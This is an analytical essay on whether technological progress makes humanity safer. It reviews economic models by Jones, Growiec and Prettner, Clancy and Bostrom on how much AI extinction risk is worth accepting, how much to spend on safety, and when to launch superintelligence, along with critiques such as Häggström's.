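Researchers still dispute how much each cause contributed to the fall in infectious disease. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtered and chlorinated water accounted for nearly half the fall in mortality in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later reanalysed the period and found a much smaller effect.

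Medicine at first contributed little to the fall in American mortality. John and Sonja McKinlay estimated in 1977 that medical measures against particular infections explained at most about 3.5% of the fall since 1900, because most of these diseases had declined before an effective drug or vaccine existed. But deaths from infectious diseases fell fastest, by 8.2% a year, between 1938 and 1952, as the first antibacterial drugs spread. Seema Jayachandran and colleagues found that sulfa drugs, introduced in the 1930s, cut deaths from pneumonia by 17–32%.

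The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that income growth accounted for only 10–25% of the worldwide rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. The rest came from knowledge and public health measures, which poor countries could also adopt. This fits Crawford's account, because that knowledge included scientific discoveries such as the germ theory of disease, but it is evidence against the simpler claim that growth makes people safe by making them rich.

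### How much richer societies pay for safety

The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones proposed a reason why safety should nevertheless take a growing share of income. In "The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending" (2007), they noted that American health spending had risen from about 5% of national income in 1950 to about 15% in 2000. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their well-being, but an extra year of life gives them another year in which to enjoy everything they have. In a simple version of their model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

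b × c^(γ−1) − 1 ÷ (γ−1),

where c is yearly consumption, b sets how good life is overall, and γ is, as before, how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, b is 5 and c is 1, a year of life is worth 4 years' consumption. If c doubles, it is worth 9. Hall and Jones projected that the best level of health spending would probably exceed 30% of national income by the middle of this century.

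Health spending is an imperfect measure of safety because it also rises with medical prices, insurance coverage and the age of the population. In the United States, its share of GDP barely changed between 2010 and 2019, although incomes grew. Wages give more direct evidence, because employers usually have to pay more for dangerous work. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn used this extra pay to estimate how much Americans valued their lives between 1940 and 1980. They found that a 10% rise in income raised that value by 15–17%.

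Jones took the argument further in "Life and Growth" (2016), where researchers can work on either better consumer goods or life-saving technologies. If γ is high enough, a society that keeps getting richer moves its researchers towards saving lives. The best growth rate of consumption may then be much lower than the maximum, and in some cases zero. Progress advocates can cite the paper as evidence that growth leads to safety, but it also implies that a rich society may be right to accept slower growth in consumption.

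All this evidence concerns what people pay to protect themselves and their families, or the pay they demand for risking their own lives. It does not show that they will pay to protect humanity. Although rich countries spend a lot on health, the world spends very little on preventing existential catastrophes.

### Learning from failures people survive

The main objection to relying on this history is that most of the improvements followed accidents. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Designers could then build safer aircraft. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and a law the next year required companies to test drugs for safety. Government scientists did not publish full guidelines for these tests until 1959.

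Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of failing each time people use it, and each failure teaches them enough to halve that chance. If they survive the failures, it will take five of them, and an average of 310 uses, to bring the risk down to about 0.3%. If the first failure kills everyone, the risk stays at 10% per use, and the chance of surviving 20 uses is about 12%.

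We can also learn little from falling death rates about the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century is equivalent to about 180 expected deaths per 100,000 people per year, none of which appear in mortality statistics. The annual American death rate from infectious disease has fallen by about 760 per 100,000, more than four times as much. If only living people count, technology may therefore have made Americans much safer overall even if Ord is right. On the impersonal view it may not have, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

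Some dangers have clearly grown with human capability. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the Castle Bravo test nine years later was about 1,000 times as powerful. The knowledge that helps people make vaccines can also help them make pathogens more dangerous. Nielsen (2024) argues more generally in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding brings ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Crawford told the Future of Life Institute that one could plausibly argue that everyday risk falls while the risk of a massive disaster rises, though he was not sure it was true.

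But danger need not keep rising. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Most of that reduction came from treaties and the end of the Cold War, not from a technical defence.

### Crawford's reply and its limits

Crawford agrees that people can't keep waiting for disasters. He argues that more powerful technology requires more safety work in advance, and that researchers have already started it. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments for about eight months before a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on safety rules. Early cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, whereas companies test self-driving cars extensively before putting them on the road. OpenAI tested its o1 model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, before releasing it.

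These examples show that people can organise before a disaster, but not that their precautions would prevent one. The experiments discussed at Asilomar turned out to be less dangerous than some had feared, and regulators later relaxed the rules. Crawford also cites a study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and adds that the cars had caused no deaths. The study is good evidence about common injuries, but it covered about 25 million miles, over which average American driving causes only about 0.3 deaths, so it is very weak evidence about rare disasters.

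Crawford acknowledges that foresight has limits. Early users of X-rays did not suspect that rays they couldn't see or feel might harm them, and some technicians lost their hands. Alexander Fleming warned that bacteria could become resistant to penicillin, but doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway. Crawford argues that broad progress is the best answer to dangers nobody predicted, because general scientific knowledge and wealth help against them. He wants specific protections against known dangers and, where necessary, narrow or temporary bans. For example, he would stop experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous, because he thinks their benefits are minor.

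The historical record is most useful for dangers that also occur on a smaller scale. Ordinary outbreaks let people test vaccines and ventilation that might also work against an engineered pathogen, and aviation regulators learn from anonymous incident reports as well as from crashes. People still have to act on such warnings. The Roots of Progress observed in 2022 that the risk of a new pandemic from an unknown pathogen still seemed neglected, even after Covid.

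Liability and insurance are harder to apply to existential risks. Compensation made factories safer because employers had to pay for injuries, which were frequent enough for insurers to price. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and a company could not pay for a disaster that cost far more than its assets.

The record helps least with a danger that might appear too suddenly to correct. In an exchange in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, a reader asked Crawford about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Crawford called AI safety a real issue and said it was mostly a job for the people building the technology, but he thought such scenarios were well beyond anyone's ability to predict. If he is right, developers cannot rely on foresight to prevent a hard takeoff, and they may not have a smaller accident to learn from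 first.

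## How much risk economic growth is worth

If developers can neither foresee a catastrophe nor learn about it from smaller accidents, faster growth may come with some chance of extinction. Several economists have tried to calculate how large a chance is worth taking. They use the methods governments use to decide how much to spend on safer roads, and their answers range from almost no risk to any risk short of certain extinction. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

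### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year, asked how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. After T years of use, expected well-being is proportional to

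e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ × e^(gT),

where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero.

One more year of use adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). The extra year is worth the risk as long as δ × u(c) is no larger than g × c × u′(c), or

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) ≤ g ÷ δ.

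The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. Jones put consumption at about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10, and the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from six to ten years of consumption.

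Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The value of a year of life then rises by 1 whenever log c rises by 1. It has to rise by 4, which means consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 years, and the total risk is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%.

Jones reports the same figures. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

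At a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop using the AI at once. Jones calls both risk figures made up. Lower risks lead to stranger results. At 0.1% a year, the rule implies that society should use the AI for 940 years, which multiplies consumption by about 10^41 and carries a 61% chance of extinction. The safer the AI is each year, the more total risk the planner accepts, because logarithmic well-being keeps rising without limit as consumption grows.

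### A ceiling on well-being

Many economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than the logarithm implies. They describe the speed with γ, the same quantity that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, where 1 gives the logarithm. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. Keeping growth at 10% and risk at 1% a year, Jones found:

| γ | Best time to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
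|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 2, the tolerance for risk falls sharply because well-being has a ceiling. If today's consumption is set to 1, Jones's figures imply u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so well-being is 6 today and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

Poorer people have more to gain from economic growth. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk. But a risk of human extinction falls on everyone, including people unwilling to take it.

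Jones's second model has a single risk, taken when people first adopt the AI, and consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI. If the AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, well-being would rise from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if there were no other growth. But ordinary growth would produce much of that gain without the AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2.6%. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

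### Longer lives

The tolerance for risk returns if AI also helps people live longer. Jones assumed that 1% of people die each year and that a successful AI might halve the rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest one-time risks worth taking for growth of 10% a year:

| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
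| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Nearly all the increase in the lower rows comes from longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience, net of births, and by another 1% for the chance of dying. A constant benefit is then worth 50 times its annual value (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 times (1 ÷ 0.015), so a 25% risk of losing everything would be acceptable even if nobody became richer.

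In slides summarising this work, Jones (2025) said that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. That is reasonable for one person deciding whether to take an experimental drug, but it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and that their view would justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

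The second model also offers only two choices, adopting the AI now or never. Jones notes that waiting may be better while researchers can still reduce the risk. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that the best choice includes a pause under some assumptions.

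### Why the answer changes around one

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks a similar question about an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% a year without the takeover to perhaps 30% with it, and calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept. They call γ "risk aversion" and consider 1.5 realistic. Well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1, but at 1 or below, enormous wealth can bring enormous well-being, which may outweigh the loss of everything.

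With a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 45% when risk aversion is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. But these results also depend on how close people already are to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If risk aversion is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six years that Jones derived from official values of life.

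The last column of this table repeats the calculation with their growth and discount rates but keeps the value of a year of life at six years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but at their preferred setting, a realistic value of life raises the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe from one in 360 to about one in six. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would reject the gamble on the original figures but accept it on the adjusted ones.

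Growiec and Prettner also warn that these models use the same number to describe how people spread consumption over their lives, which economists can observe, and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, which they can't. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who decide how much risk to take have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and that competition may make them feel forced to gamble.

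Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with 30% annual growth, people would return to today's standard of living in about seven years.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

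In the March 2025 draft, Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only people now alive, he found that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Changing one assumption at a time puts the best amount to spend on reducing the risk between 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if one future generation counts too. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

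The baseline answer appears too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at the paper's figure for GDP. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones values removing even the whole 1% risk at only $100,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, since the draft measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life in single years of consumption.

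With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case brings about 41 cents in benefits. It brings more than it costs if the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.5%. At 5%, it brings about two dollars in benefits. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next decade.

Jones's more modest recommendation is easier to defend. He writes in the abstract of his published chapter that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, which Stanford GSB (2026) put at more than $310 billion. Over ten years this would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would cut the risk by that much. The baseline assumptions imply a cut of only about 0.03 points, but the first few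 billion dollars of safety research could easily achieve more per dollar than those assumptions allow.

The economist Judith Chevalier discussed Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She accepted the paper's main conclusion but noted that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. A country that funds safety research bears the full cost, while people everywhere benefit, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

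### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy applied a similar calculation to science as a whole, leaving out AI risk. In his preferred estimate, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, through higher incomes and better health, as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He models the danger from engineered viruses as a sudden jump in yearly risk that comes sooner if science speeds up.

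Stopping science for a year would, in principle, give people future medicines and inventions a year late, but also spare them a year of exposure to the new danger. Clancy also considers two extreme cases. In one, the danger begins immediately unless science pauses at once, which makes the pause most valuable. In the other, it is already too late to prevent the danger, so a pause only gives up the benefits of science.

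Excluding catastrophes that end civilisation, the benefits in his model outweigh the costs as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year. With eight billion people alive, that is about 12 million deaths a year, more than all recorded deaths from Covid.

Clancy takes his forecasts from the tournament of specialists and superforecasters. Its 170 participants typically spent dozens of hours debating the questions and revising their answers. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2050, while the median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance.

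The specialists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply that such a pandemic has about a 0.36% chance of happening each year between those dates. The average one would have to kill about 42% of humanity for the annual death rate to reach Clancy's limit of 0.15%. The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 0.06% a year, so the death rate would stay below the limit even if every such pandemic killed everyone. On either set of forecasts, faster science looks worthwhile if we count only the deaths of people alive at the time.

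Clancy regards these as the best forecasts available, though not necessarily correct. The organisers could pay prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This encourages people to understand each other's views but can't show who is right about 2050.

### When later generations count

Counting future generations does not change Jones's stopping rule. In his first model, the gain from faster growth lasts forever, so every later person shares in it, just as every later person loses if humanity dies out. Counting more of them therefore multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. This result holds only because the model assumes that consumption would never rise again without the AI.

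Once growth continues without the AI, a longer view makes people more cautious. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite wealth is

1/7 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 ÷ d),

where d is the yearly discount rate, including deaths, and 0.02 is ordinary growth. At d = 2% this gives 7.1%. At 0.1% it gives 0.7%, and at 0.01% only 0.07%. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the same ceiling, so the AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would cost them everything that follows.

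Longer lives appear to reverse this. When Jones lowered the discount rate and assumed that AI would halve mortality, the acceptable risk rose to about 91%, partly because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example without this faster growth, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up all well-being would accept a 50% risk.

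These results again compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Suppose instead that a more cautious society would achieve the same longer lives 50 years later. In Jones's simpler example, the delay would halve the value of those 50 years, a loss equivalent to 25 years. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, avoiding that loss justifies a risk of only about 1 in 40,000.

Counting one future generation can change whether spending to prevent extinction is worthwhile. In Jones's model, it triples the value of preventing extinction. This raises the return on the first dollar in his baseline case, with the units corrected, from about 41 cents to $1.22. Under the specialists' forecasts, counting the long-run future can also reverse Clancy's conclusion about faster science.

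In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do on preventing catastrophes. They advise governments not to base this spending on concern for the far future at all, because giving the far future full weight would justify preventing catastrophe even if it required extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and they think democratic governments cannot act on that.

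## What caution costs in lives

Holding back a new technology that would cure diseases means that some patients alive today will die when they could have lived. Researchers can estimate such deaths best in medicine, because once a delayed drug reaches patients, they can measure how many lives it saves each year.

### Drugs and vaccines

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before they sell it. Some patients die while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waits for the evidence. In a 1985 article, the policy analyst Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

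Estimates of this kind multiply the length of a delay by the number of lives a drug saves each year. If a heart drug would save 10,000 people a year and arrives three years late, the estimate attributes 30,000 deaths to the delay. The total therefore depends heavily on a few very effective drugs.

A 1992 law offers a better test. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. But the FDA gained speed by adding staff, so the result does not show that weaker standards of proof would save lives.

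Covid-19 vaccines show the harm from delay on a larger scale. Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January 2020, but mass vaccination in Europe and the United States began only in December. In a 2024 study, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues used a model of the pandemic to estimate that about 8.3 million fewer people would have died if vaccines had been ready within 100 days. Only part of the delay came from caution, since companies also had to build up production. The trials were useful too, because some vaccines worked less well than hoped. CureVac's used the same basic technology as Moderna's but was less than 50% effective.

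Thalidomide is the best-known case in which caution prevented harm. Doctors in dozens of countries gave this sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application from September 1960, kept asking for more evidence until the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. The FDA counted 17 affected American children, whose mothers had taken trial samples or tablets from abroad. In West Germany the drug harmed roughly 5,000 children among about four million births over four years. The United States had more than four million births a year, so one year of sales at the German rate might have harmed about 5,000 American children.

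Caution about medicines can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, although the balance varies. In all these cases the harm was limited, and people could later withdraw a bad drug or approve a good one. Bostrom has made a similar comparison for a technology that might kill everyone.

### A patient facing surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to arrive. He adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view, which he emphasised in *Astronomical Waste*, for possible future work.

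Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one some critics make to Russian roulette. The surgery could kill the patient at once or add many healthy years. Without it, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

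Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death now and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the chance stays constant, people live another 1/m years on average. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises quality-adjusted life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁ > q₀ ÷ m₀,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

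Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and if medicine could hold everyone at that rate, they would live another 1,400 years on average. With no change in quality of life, the limit on x is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

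In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under these assumptions. It also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait while researchers make the system safer.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the risk at launch is p and safety research lowers it by a proportion r each year. Another year of waiting removes r × p of the risk, and people also live through that year, which is worth a fraction m₁ of the long life they hope for. But a fraction m₀ of them die during the year and lose their 1 − p chance of that long life. The gains and losses balance when

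r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p),

so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, p is 19%. The formula gives the first column of risks in this table, and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
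|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly and hardly worthwhile if it improves very slowly. Suppose launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 1% of its value each year. Waiting ten years lowers the risk only to 45%, while 22% of the people now alive die in the meantime. In the model, the best choice is therefore to launch at once.

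Binder published a simpler model in 2021, which Bostrom cites. Binder wanted to maximise the chance that humanity survives, so individual deaths do not count in that model. People should wait as long as the chance that the system is safe grows by a larger percentage each year than the hazard rate h from all other causes. If the risk at launch falls steadily, they should stop waiting when

p = h ÷ (h + r).

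If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, Binder's rule is to launch once the risk reaches about 1%. Bostrom's formula is almost the same, but it replaces the 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out with the 2.5% yearly chance that an individual dies. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 38 years under Binder's rule and a little over nine under Bostrom's. People who agree about every danger can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whether they count individual deaths or only the end of humanity.

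Binder also noticed that publishing a safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely. A government or company that cares mostly about its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity, and the technique could lower the risk just enough to persuade it to launch. This matters only if something would otherwise have stopped the launch, since an unobstructed group would eventually have launched anyway at a risk it found acceptable.

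### Discounting and aversion to risk

The figures so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a pure discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, an average of 1,400 years of life is worth only 33 years today, and 40 years is worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now would be better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%.

Other assumptions lengthen or shorten the recommended wait. This table shows the waits Bostrom recommends for a risk that starts at 50%. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

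| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are somewhat averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Better lives after the launch make people more impatient, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is below 34%, however good those lives would be, because waiting raises their chance of getting them.

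The last row assumes that each extra year adds less value to a life that is already long. Bostrom takes the level of risk aversion from health economics research, but it is mild. At that level, and with no discounting, someone would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Most people would probably refuse that gamble, and estimates based on lives of ordinary length may not apply to lives of 1,400 years.

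The waits are fairly similar when safety improves quickly. When it improves by only 1% a year, they range from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. Understanding why the answer changes is therefore more useful than any single figure in the tables.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately before the system exists, then much faster once researchers can examine the finished system and use it to help them. Very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. After that, the work would slow down because the easiest problems would be solved.

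For example, suppose that the risk is 20% when the system is ready and that work on the finished system would halve it within a year. At that speed, people should wait as long as the risk is above 3.4%. After a year the risk has fallen to 10%. If further work would then reduce it by only 10% a year, that threshold rises to 19%, so they should launch. The best pause therefore lasts about as long as the period of rapid progress.

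In Bostrom's more detailed version, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. If people can also choose how fast to build the system, it is often best to build it sooner and spend some of the time saved on a pause, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence quickly and then pause depends on two things that may not happen. Studying the finished system during the pause must make it safer, and nobody has measured how much safer a year of study would make it. Developers must also be able to pause, but Bostrom notes that the leading one is at most a few months ahead, which could be too short for the pause he recommends. If they hurried and then could not pause, the world would have taken the risk of hurrying without the safety benefit of the pause.

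He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this model the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time. One pass therefore raises the odds that the risk is 5% rather than 80% almost fivefold, but it barely helps distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

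With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

### The old and the young

The best time to launch also depends on age. If the risk falls by 10% a year and future years count equally, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. From a starting risk of 50%, the older person would wait about four months and the younger one nearly 13 years.

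Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. People who are poor, old or ill tend to have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait for better odds.

Bostrom rejects the view that extra years matter much less to someone who has already had a full life of 70 years, which would give the young the stronger claim and favor a later launch. He argues that old age is now often a time of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even under present conditions, many old people value their lives highly. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

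### How much depends on longer lives

The case for hurrying is much weaker if superintelligence doesn't greatly extend lives. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under the formula is a little over nine years when superintelligence gives people 1,400 years, but about 20 years when it gives them 60.

The best wait is also longer if medicine improves without superintelligence. If it cut the yearly chance of death by 90%, the best wait would be about 32 years, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom considers such cases and agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much later launch. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that speeding it up would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile.

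In the model, death is the worst outcome and everyone gets the long life if the launch succeeds. Several readers doubted both assumptions. A few powerful people might control the system and keep its benefits for themselves, or use it to make others' lives worse than death. Either possibility would lower the risk worth taking.

### People who do not exist yet

Most existential-risk scholars would object that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He has replied to such criticism that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical position, and that working out the implications of one part at a time is normal in philosophy.

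In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this restriction as a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's paper as a case for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he only calculated what one ethical view implies. The charge is only partly fair. Bostrom states his assumption in both the abstract and the conclusion, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the abstract opens with the surgery comparison before it mentions the assumption, so a hurried reader could easily remember the comparison and forget the assumption.

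Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the acceptable wait. One reader suggested that people might give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Like Jones's calculations, the simple model treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. Another reader pointed out that most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares about the future should prefer that to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, and that his later models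 are more cautious. The comparison still shows that the simple model gives no weight to future generations.

People also care about their children. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. That may be true among living relatives, but Häggström objects that he also cares about people not yet born, whom Bostrom's comparison does not include.

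Defenders of the paper doubted that many people share this concern, pointing to falling birth rates and to how little governments spend on the distant future. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critics are right about that difference, since someone may save nothing for people who will live in 500 years and still be horrified at the thought that nobody will be alive then.

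### Consent

Häggström thinks that developers should have people's informed consent before they build superintelligence, because nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström sees a "shockingly elitist mindset" in this omission.

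He also doubts that most people would accept the trade. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom doesn't show that people would accept the trade either.

Some defenders of speed think delay wrongs people. One argued that a government that blocks AI development, and so delays a cure, harms the patients who die waiting, much as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. On this view, a pause must also be justified to the people who will die because of it, and nobody has asked for their consent. The same defender objected that if every possible future person counts fully, the billions now alive hardly matter.

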